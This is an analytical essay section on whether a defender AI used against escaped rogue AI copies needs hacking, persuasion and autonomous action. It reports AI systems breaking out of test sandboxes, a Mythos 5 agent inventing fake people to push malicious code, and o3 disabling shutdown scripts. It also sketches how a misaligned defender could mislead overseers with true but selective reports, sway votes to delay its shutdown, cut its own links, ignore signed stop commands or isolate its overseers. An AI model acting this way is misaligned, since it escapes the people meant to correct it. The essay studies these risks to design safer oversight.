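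This explanation is plausible, because repairing a flaw and writing an exploit both require understanding how a program behaves when given input its author did not expect. But it is the developer's account of its own model, and Mythos Preview's high scores on both coding and cyber tests do not prove that one ability produced the other.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders should deliberately train AI agents to attack, so that they can predict which flaws criminals will use and fix them first. Software security has long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. A sophisticated attack took months of expert work, so criminals saved such attacks for valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of small targets at almost no extra cost, so it can fail most of the time and still make a profit. Developers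 try to prevent this by filtering training data, training models to refuse, and controlling who has access. Zhuo and colleagues expect these measures to fail against an attacker who downloads a model and retrains it.

They recommend training these agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. Ranges suit reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success, because an attack either works or fails. The training would have three limits:

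- Developers would test each version's offensive skill and decide from the result where it may run and who may use it.
- The attacking agent would stay inside isolated ranges, with the least access it needs and logs that nobody can secretly alter.
- Developers would use records of its attacks to train separate defensive agents, which would only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They would release only these defensive agents.

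The last of these limits is the most relevant to misalignment because it would keep the most dangerous system away from real networks. An AI confined to a cyber range could still work well on patching and on test attacks against replicas of an organisation's own systems, but it could not search other people's networks or disable a hostile system.

Two further problems affect all three limits. First, if cyber skill comes from general coding skill, an agent trained only to diagnose and repair flaws may still be able to exploit them. "Defensive-only" would then describe what the agent normally does, with little bearing on what it could do if its goals were wrong. Second, the isolation has to hold against a system that developers have trained to break into computers. Zhuo and colleagues note that agents sometimes exploit faults in a test environment instead of solving the task. In July 2026,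 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cyber tests and entered the real systems of three organisations.

Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objections that criminals may avoid unreliable AI tools and that AI progress may stall. They reply that criminals quickly adopted phishing kits and other crude tools once these made attacks cheaper, and that relying on a slowdown would be a gamble. They concede a risk of misuse, since it would be hard to ensure that only responsible researchers used expert-level hacking agents, but they do not discuss whether such an agent might develop harmful goals of its own.

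### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit opens only one machine, so a defender AI has to get through many machines in sequence to search a network or disable a system spread across it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this ability in cyber ranges, which contain several machines and a series of flaws that an attacker has to work through. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. Epoch AI reports that it completed "Cooling Tower", the range that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

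The institute had explicitly told the model to attack and given it network access, so the results do not show that it would attack unprompted. The simulated networks were also vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute found the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. These tests are from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since released several newer Mythos models. Epoch AI described the first of them, Mythos 5, as a modest improvement.

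How much of this skill the agency needs depends on how well the copy protects itself. If the copy is on a neglected office computer, a moderately skilled defender AI might get in. But a capable copy could patch the machines it occupies, change their passwords and watch for intruders. The agency would then need an AI that can break into a system while a capable opponent defends it, and such an AI could also break into most of the world's poorly defended computers.

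Patching software leaves fewer machines that a copy can break into, but it also makes it harder for the agency to break into the machines where a copy is already running. An agency that relied on the cooperation of cloud companies would avoid this problem, because a company can switch off its own server however well the copy has patched it.

### Entering other people's machines to protect them

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread between computers through a flaw in Windows. Within days somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch. It then searched for more computers to enter. Its author programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

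Welchia's searching produced so much traffic that it clogged networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in and an internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The worm apparently did what its author intended, on machines where nobody had asked for help, but the author seems to have caused the harm by underestimating the traffic. Welchia is therefore not evidence that a defensive program can acquire wrong goals. It does show how much damage a program can do by acting on a very large number of machines before anyone can correct it, and a defender AI with wrong goals could do damage in the same way.

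The FBI has done similar work with much tighter limits. In April 2021, the US Justice Department announced that a court had authorised the FBI to remove malicious programs that hackers had left as back doors on hundreds of American email servers. The FBI sent a command through each back door that made the server delete the back door. It did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software. In January 2025, the department announced a second operation, which removed a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. The FBI had tested the deletion command beforehand.

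The FBI needed relatively little offensive ability for these operations because the intruders had already broken into the machines and left a means of control that it could use. Warrants specified which machines the FBI could enter and what it could do there. People chose the single command and could check its effects in advance.

A rogue AI would probably be harder to remove. It might leave no back door, and it could notice the first deletions and change how it hides. The FBI would need an AI that could find new ways in and adapt during the operation, so nobody could test every command beforehand. A court could still limit the AI's authority to certain machines and actions. FBI officers stay within a warrant because they obey the law and answer to a judge if they don't, but a misaligned AI that could enter other machines might ignore the warrant.

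### What vetted access protects against

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their strongest cyber abilities to selected defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme and a defensive initiative called Daybreak. In Anthropic's verification programme, individuals show a government identity document and organisations supply their registration details. Organisations that want Red Team Access attest that they carry out background checks on staff. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

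These checks are a sensible answer to misuse because they make it harder for a criminal to get help with a break-in and leave a record if an approved user turns out to be dishonest. But they examine only the users. If the defender AI has acquired the goal of keeping the servers it seizes, it will have that goal even if all its users are honest. Anthropic assesses this danger separately in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

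Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) described a further precaution. Many customers would receive only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, and could not instruct the model directly. Anthropic's reason is that a malicious user could otherwise steer the model towards an attack. The precaution limits what a user can get from the model, but the model still reads the customer's code and looks for ways to break it.

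Some of the accompanying rules would also restrict a misaligned AI. In Anthropic's scanning product, a person must approve every patch before anyone can apply it, which would stop the AI from changing software unnoticed. This protection depends on careful review, because a misaligned AI might write a patch that fixes one flaw and quietly adds another. Glasswing has shown that skilled reviewers are scarce.

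Vetting can increase the danger from misalignment, because an approved user gets a model with fewer of the safeguards that block offensive work, and those safeguards might also have stopped a misaligned model from launching an attack on its own. The agency would want even fewer safeguards. Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data or devices in every tier, and its red teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test. None of the tiers appears to cover an AI that enters strangers' computers to disable a rogue copy, so the agency would have to negotiate looser terms or build the system itself.

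## Persuasion and deception: countering an adversary that works through people

In the surveillance example, a student registered two cloud accounts for a fee. An escaped copy that can't pass an identity check needs a person to do this for it. Patching and hacking won't deal with the student, so someone has to persuade the student to stop, or at least to answer the agency's questions.

### Why a defender might need to influence people

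Hiring such a helper is already easy. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks on public view that month and found that 99 had arrived through software channels. The median pay was $25 per worker, and some tasks involved creating accounts or standing in for another person. People can use the same channels, so this doesn't prove that an AI posted any of the tasks. But the workers could not tell, because the site labelled almost every poster as human, including those behind all 99 tasks. An AI agent that hires people also gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026).

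A rogue AI could also deceive people who would never work for it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside its tests, or when the agent understood that its targets were real. The behaviour varies a lot between models. The journalist Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in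 0–13%.

The agency may have to persuade its own side as well. For example, it might need a minister's approval within the hour to cut off servers that a hospital supplier also uses, while the copy is emailing the minister's staff to say that the alarm is false. It might also have to persuade owners to install its security patch after the copy spreads a rumour that the patch is spyware. The agency may want to deceive the copy too, by setting out decoys that draw it into the open.

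### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive an AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The table compares each group of human persuaders with the AI systems. The baseline is people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

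| Persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

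The AI seems to have won by producing more text. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6%.

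Most of this had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation.

The fading matters little if a minister has to approve a shutdown within the hour, because the minister only needs to stay persuaded for that long. The difference in stakes matters more, because the participants were online volunteers talking to strangers and had only a pound to give away. A minister with advisers and a career to protect may be considerably harder to persuade.

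### Whether persuasion depends on the truth

If AI were much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, a misaligned defender would have trouble lying to its overseers. Early results were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something else with it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The reduction was still about 20% in corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in September 2026, which had 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. According to *EXPERT REACTION*, from the science news service Scimex,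 a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

But that study only asked the AI to argue for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told the same models to argue in either direction. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and chance decided whether the AI would argue for it or against it. These are the average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments:

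| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. When the researchers told it to stick to the truth, the harmful effect fell by roughly two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. In a fourth experiment, the researchers explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even among the people it was supposed to convince.

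The truth did have some advantages. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People who heard a theory refuted were also much more willing to share posts against it than people who heard one promoted were to share posts supporting it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below where it had started.

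Other experiments also found that listeners are poor at telling good claims from bad. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found, across 76,977 people and 19 models, that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So a model's persuasiveness depends only weakly on truth, and much of that dependence comes from how developers restrict the model.

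An agency therefore can't rely on ordering its defender AI to say only true things. The order would help with a defender that tries to follow instructions, but a misaligned one could ignore it, or obey it and still mislead. Even when restricted to true statements, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points, which Costello and colleagues attribute partly to "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a defender could report nine real break-ins and omit a tenth that it committed itself, and its report would pass any fact-check.

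The agency would also find it harder to correct false claims than the researchers did in the laboratory. The researchers could check the AI's claims against public information, and they corrected the false ones within minutes. Nobody else can correct claims about network data that only the defender AI has read.

### Decoys

Deceiving the copy takes a different skill. One tool is a honeypot, a decoy computer with no real users, so anyone who touches it is suspicious. Defenders can also plant decoy passwords that reveal a thief who tries to use them. People have set such traps for human intruders for decades, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting them to AI attackers, for instance by hiding instructions in a decoy to confuse an AI agent that reads them.

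*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one of the more complete decoy defenses. Before any attack, a language model studies a web application's source code and plans a matching decoy. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends everything the visitor does next, including working exploits, to an isolated copy of the application. In tests against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026, no real target was compromised and every confirmed exploit landed on the isolated copy.

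It is less clear how much decoys themselves help in general. *Optional Traps* (2026) observes that few studies compare a system that has decoys with one that has the same repairs but no decoys. Capable attackers may also learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attack tool that identified 97% of a set of honeypots when its prompt listed clues, and 19% when it did not.

Engineers can plan decoys in advance, and the decoys work on machines, so none of this requires an AI that can sway a minister. But a defender AI that is expert at building decoys will know what gives a poor one away, so it will be better at recognising the dummy rogue servers that the agency plants to test it.

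### What a misaligned defender could do with persuasion

If a committee of five votes each year on whether to renew the defender AI's mandate, and three members are against, the defender needs to change one mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. If those rates applied to each opponent independently, the defender would win over at least one of them 86% of the time, and a human lobbyist would do so 56–71% of the time.

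Those rates almost certainly don't apply to the committee, because its members would know more about the subject than the volunteers did and would discuss it with each other. But the comparison with the lobbyist suggests that a defender with ordinary human skill at persuasion would already be dangerous in a close vote. The larger difference is in the defender's position. A lobbyist gets one meeting, while the defender AI briefs the committee's staff every day, can describe threats that nobody else can check, and, if it watches its overseers' messages, can identify which member is wavering. Nobody has yet tested whether the persuasive effect accumulates over repeated conversations.

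Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. The same skill would help it gain more authority or delay its shutdown. It would not need to hack anything, because people would give it access.

### Whether officials could do the work themselves

There is a good case that defence doesn't require persuasion, even though persuasion is useful for takeover. An official can phone the student, explain who is probably paying, and offer immunity. Websites that sell human labour can screen their tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the 303, with one false alarm. Digital signatures would let the minister's staff confirm which emails really came from the agency, and ministers could agree in advance on the evidence that justifies a shutdown, so that nobody has to persuade them during an emergency. In AISI's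 incident, the defence worked because a maintainer read the code and rejected it.

Where an AI would help, it need not be the defender AI. In 2024, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo shifted conspiracy beliefs, and the model had no access to anyone's network. The agency could run a public chatbot to answer rumours about its patch and keep it entirely separate from the system that hunts for copies. Costello, Rabb and colleagues have applied such conversations to theories about events still in progress, the situation the agency would face (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). The method also doesn't seem to rely on any special trust in machines, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that it works even when people take the AI for a human (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025).

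On the other side of the argument, a rogue AI could hold ten thousand conversations at once, and no agency has ten thousand officials to spare. If it is also more persuasive than champion debaters, officials will lose many of the arguments they do have time for. A digital signature proves who sent a message, but that helps little when people distrust the sender. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that the adversary could also make a chatbot less persuasive by convincing people that it is partisan. AISI also admits that in several cases during its incident, only human vigilance prevented failure.

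This is a fair argument for using AI to talk to the public on a large scale, but a much weaker one for giving superhuman persuasion to the system that also breaks into computers. The agency can't enter a hostile machine without an exploit, but a well-written briefing is often all a minister needs. Of the capabilities considered so far, persuasion is the one an adequate defence could most easily do without, so it is poor support for the strong version of the argument.

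The AI systems that beat the debaters were general-purpose models prompted to supply information, so a defender AI built on a similar model will probably be persuasive whether or not the agency wants it to be. The agency can at least avoid training the defender only to succeed at persuasion, which *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found pushes a model towards dishonest shortcuts. The agency can also decide whom the defender talks to, and how. The experiments suggest that if its reports to overseers could be no longer or faster than a debater's messages, it would lose its advantage over human experts but still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

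## Acting without human approval: speed, broken links and resistance to shutdown

Many of the safeguards discussed so far depend on a person, such as an officer who approves each break-in, an analyst who reads the alarm, or a minister who agrees to cut off a server. They work only if there is time to ask that person and a trustworthy way to get the answer back. A rogue AI may spread faster than officials can reply, and it may cut or forge the messages between the defender AI and its operators. Either problem gives the agency a reason to let the defender act alone.

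A defender AI that acts without human approval has more authority than one that asks first, but it isn't necessarily more capable. The agency can in principle take that authority back.

### The time budget

A defence has to detect an attack, decide what to do and act, all before the attacker does serious harm. Writing t for time, it succeeds when

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm).

The time available for human approval depends on how quickly the intruder moves and how quickly the defender AI detects it. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to get from one machine to the next, the AI takes ten minutes to notice, and isolating the machine takes two. An officer then has 18 minutes to approve the isolation, which is enough for someone who is awake and at a desk. If the intruder needs only four minutes, the defence fails however quickly the officer answers, because detection alone takes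 ten. The agency should then work on faster detection instead.

Delay does more harm when a rogue AI copies itself, because each copy can make further copies. If the number of copies doubles every d minutes, a delay of T minutes multiplies that number by 2^(T/d).

| Copies double every | After a 5-minute approval | After a one-hour approval | After a one-day approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.4 times as many | 64 times | Every machine the AI can use |
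| Hour | 1.06 times | 2 times | About 17 million times, if there are enough machines |
| Day | 1.002 times | 1.03 times | 2 times |

If the copies double every ten minutes, an agency that waits an hour for an officer's approval will face 64 times as many of them, which is a strong reason not to require approval. If they double every hour, it will face only twice as many, and the officer's judgement is probably worth the wait. Nobody has measured this rate for a frontier model copying itself across the internet, so the case for autonomy depends heavily on an unknown number.

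Autonomy also helps only if the agency notices the escape early. If copies double every ten minutes and detection takes a day, the AI will already occupy every machine it can use, and saving an hour on approval will not help. The officer also does not have to approve each machine separately. One approval could cover every copy of the escaped model, although standing permissions like this bring their own risks.

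### How fast attackers move

Older worms spread at very different speeds. Code Red, in July 2001, doubled roughly every 37 minutes at first. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. But Slammer fit in a single network packet, while an AI has to move its weights. A terabyte of weights takes over two hours to send at one gigabit per second and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. A 20-gigabyte model takes under three minutes even at the slower speed. A small model could therefore spread much faster than a large one, though it would probably be less capable.

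The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures criminals' "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the 2025 average a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion.

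CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if customers think attackers are fast. Breakout time also isn't a doubling time. If an AI's copies doubled every 27 seconds, they would outnumber the people on Earth within about 15 minutes, so no one could sustain the record rate. If they doubled every 29 minutes, an hour's delay would mean about four times as many copies. Still, the figures show that a person can sometimes respond in time to an ordinary intrusion but can't respond in time to the fastest ones.

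### Directive 3000.09

Armed forces have faced a similar time budget for decades, since a crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. American policy makes special provision for this. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Three senior officials must normally approve such a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The directive waives this review for a defensive system that meets four conditions:

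- An operator supervises it and can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- It selects only equipment as targets, not people.
- It provides local defence for a base with personnel or for a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.
- The attack is time-critical, or so large that it could overwhelm the defence.

The waiver removes only the senior review. The armed forces must still test the system, and lawyers must still check that it is legal.

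A defender AI fits this precedent poorly. The waiver covers local defence with an operator watching, while the agency wants to act on machines around the world. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it neither permits nor forbids most of what the defender would do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that commands weapons. That change alone wouldn't cover a system that only enters and disables computers.

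The rules may soon change. The latest version dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days. The memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

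Separate American guidance on choosing targets already anticipates less human involvement. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revision officials approved in April 2026. The revision describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the guidance concerns the future.

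### The Patriot losses of 2003

A human in the loop may achieve little when time is short. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft under an operator's supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

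The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado also gave no friendly identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor view of what else was in the air. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

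The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance more broadly in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched only a handful of ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units therefore faced the same base-rate problem as an agency looking for ten rogue servers among ten million. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

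The Tornado's crew died even though people made the decision to fire. Those people had a minute to decide, little information except what the computer showed them, and training that discouraged doubt. An officer who has a minute to approve a defender AI's actions, using only the defender's own report, would be in much the same position. The Patriot had no goals of its own, so its shootdowns of friendly aircraft are evidence about error, not misalignment. But a misaligned defender could create the same conditions on purpose, by presenting its request as urgent and leaving out whatever might make the officer hesitate.

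### When the link fails

Drones are the clearest example of how broken links encourage autonomy. Most drones depend on a radio connection to a pilot, who flies them, identifies targets and fires. An adversary can jam the connection by transmitting noise on the same frequency, or forge signals to mislead the drone. CSIS observes that most unmanned systems become useless once they lose the connection. One remedy is onboard software that can navigate and recognise targets without a pilot. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

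Some drones may have attacked without human control. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, from Homeland Security Newswire, reports that a Ukrainian developer said in June 2026 that ten drones had lost their communications link, then identified and attacked targets using onboard AI, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Both accounts are weak evidence, since one comes from a developer of such drones and the other is an inference from wreckage. CSIS is also inconsistent, writing first that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

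Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable. Both armies also fly drones that a pilot controls through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming can't disrupt. But an army short of soldiers would want more automation even if every link worked perfectly, because a single small drone's attack takes three to six people, according to CSIS.

The agency is less vulnerable to broken links than a drone pilot because its defender AI can sit in the same building as its operators. An adversary that cuts the building's internet connection also stops the defender from acting on distant machines. Broken links matter more if the defender sends programs into machines that a rogue copy controls. The copy might close the connection, and the program would then have to continue or stop without advice.

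If the program stops when it loses its connection, the copy can defeat it by cutting the connection. If the program instead gains more freedom, a misaligned defender has a reason to cut the connection itself. The agency could let a disconnected program finish searching one machine, forbid it to enter another, and have it delete itself after an hour. Some copies would escape, but losing the connection would not give a program indefinite freedom.

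### Stop commands and impostors

The agency must be able to stop its defender AI. An adversary would also like to stop it, and the easiest way may be to impersonate the agency, which will work if the defender obeys every stop command. A defender that resists impostors may also end up resisting its operators.

Suppose the defender judges whether each command is genuine by its wording, timing and source address. Under a lenient standard, it might reject 1% of genuine commands and obey 5% of forged ones. Under a strict standard, it might reject 20% of genuine commands and obey 0.1% of forged ones. The strict standard becomes more attractive if an adversary can keep trying. If each forgery has an independent chance of success, a hundred of them would stop the lenient defender 99% of the time and the strict one about 10% of the time. The agency therefore has a reason to choose the strict standard,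 even though the defender would then reject one genuine command in five.

Even a defender with the right goals might have reason to resist shutdown. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled shutdown as a game in which a machine is unsure whether its planned action would help or harm people. It can act at once, or wait and let a person veto the action. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once, because the person blocks only harmful actions.

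Suppose an action has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 units on average. Waiting for a human who reliably vetoes the action when it would do harm is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell's game has no impostor, but one is easy to add. If an impostor controls the veto with probability q and always uses it, waiting is worth only 9(1 − q). Once q exceeds about 22%, this is less than 7, and a well-meaning defender would do more good by ignoring the veto.

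Digital signatures can make q much smaller. The operators sign each command with a secret key, and the defender checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. Forging a signature without the secret key is practically impossible, and a genuine command always passes if it arrives intact. A serial number on each command lets the defender reject old commands that an adversary has recorded and sent again. For messages that get through, cryptography almost eliminates the two errors a defender makes when it has to guess, which are obeying a forged command and rejecting a genuine one.

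The adversary can still steal a key or persuade an officer to sign. The agency could guard against this by requiring several signatures, but that would make a genuine shutdown harder. Suppose five officers hold keys, the adversary has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, and each officer is out of reach 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Signatures needed to stop the defender | Chance that the adversary can stop it | Chance that the agency can't |
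|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of the five | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring one signature is better if the agency mainly fears its own defender, and three if it mainly fears the adversary. Both rules are far better than guessing. In practice, key thefts may not be independent, since one break-in at the agency could expose all five keys.

A signature shows who sent a command, but whether the defender obeys depends on its goals. A misaligned defender that wants to keep the servers it has seized could confirm that the command is genuine and then ignore it, claim that it never arrived, or copy itself elsewhere before stopping. It could also claim that somebody had stolen the key, which would be hard to rule out during an attack.

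The agency therefore has to train the defender to be corrigible, meaning ready to accept correction, or use a switch that doesn't need its cooperation. A separate device could check the signature and cut the power. This works well if the defender runs on machines the agency controls and can't break into the device. But an agency that expects attacks will want backup copies in several places, automatic restarts and the ability to move to a new site. All three would help a misaligned defender survive a genuine shutdown, and they closely resemble autonomous replication, which is on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s list.

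Some laboratory evidence suggests that a system may resist shutdown without any wish to survive. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, and did so in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In tests by Google DeepMind researchers, the resistance stopped once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. The models are old, and clearer instructions seem to fix the problem easily. But an agency would train its defender to complete missions while an adversary interferes, and the defender might learn to treat a genuine shutdown command as more interference.

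### Limiting fast action to what people can undo

The agency might not have to choose between speed and approval if it lets the defender AI take reversible actions at once and requires an officer to approve the rest. The obvious candidate for immediate action is isolation, which cuts a machine off from the network but leaves its programs and data intact, so someone can reconnect it if the alarm was false. Deleting a system or attacking a foreign network would still need approval.

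This solves much of the speed problem. Delay is harmful because a copy can spread in the meantime, and isolation stops the spread while giving the officer hours to investigate. If the cloud company cooperates, isolating a machine doesn't require an exploit either. In keeping with least privilege, the company could give the defender a tool that isolates a machine for two hours and does nothing else. A misaligned defender with only this tool would be a nuisance, but it would struggle to take over anything.

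How well this works depends on the number of false alarms. In the surveillance example, a single test flagged about 10,000 innocent servers, and an analyst needed two hours to check each one. Ten analysts could check only ten alarms before the two-hour isolations expired, so nearly every rogue copy would come back online unexamined. A second test whose errors were unrelated to the first's would reduce the total to about 20 alarms. The same analysts could check those in four hours, so the agency would need to extend the isolation only once.

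Reversing an action on a computer doesn't always reverse its effects. Reconnecting a hospital's server restores access to its data, but doesn't help a patient who needed treatment while the server was offline. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and disruption to airlines and hospitals lasted for days. The agency could exempt hospitals and power stations from automatic isolation, though a rogue AI that learned of the exemption would try to hide in their systems.

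Reversal also requires somebody able to do it. A misaligned defender could start by isolating its overseers' computers and the console they use to reconnect machines. Each isolation could be reversed by itself, but together they could leave nobody able to reverse them. The agency can reduce this danger by letting every isolation expire automatically, keeping the overseers' machines outside the tool's reach and capping the number of machines the defender can isolate at once. But a cap of a thousand machines would make the defender useless against a copy that had already reached a million.

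Isolation doesn't work on a network where nobody cooperates. If a hostile state runs the machine, the agency has to break in or attack the connection from outside, and it can't be sure it can undo the effects. A rule that allows fast action only when it is reversible would therefore exclude some of the operations against rival AI that the agency might most want to do quickly.

### Automated defenders that react to each other

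Other organizations will have defender AIs too. Suppose the agency's defender probes a foreign server that it suspects of running a copy of a rogue AI. Another country's defender mistakes the probe for an attack, blocks the agency's addresses and probes back. The agency's defender takes this as evidence that a rogue AI controls the server, and isolates every machine in contact with it. Both systems may be doing what their makers intended, and the exchange could end before an officer on either side reads the first alert.

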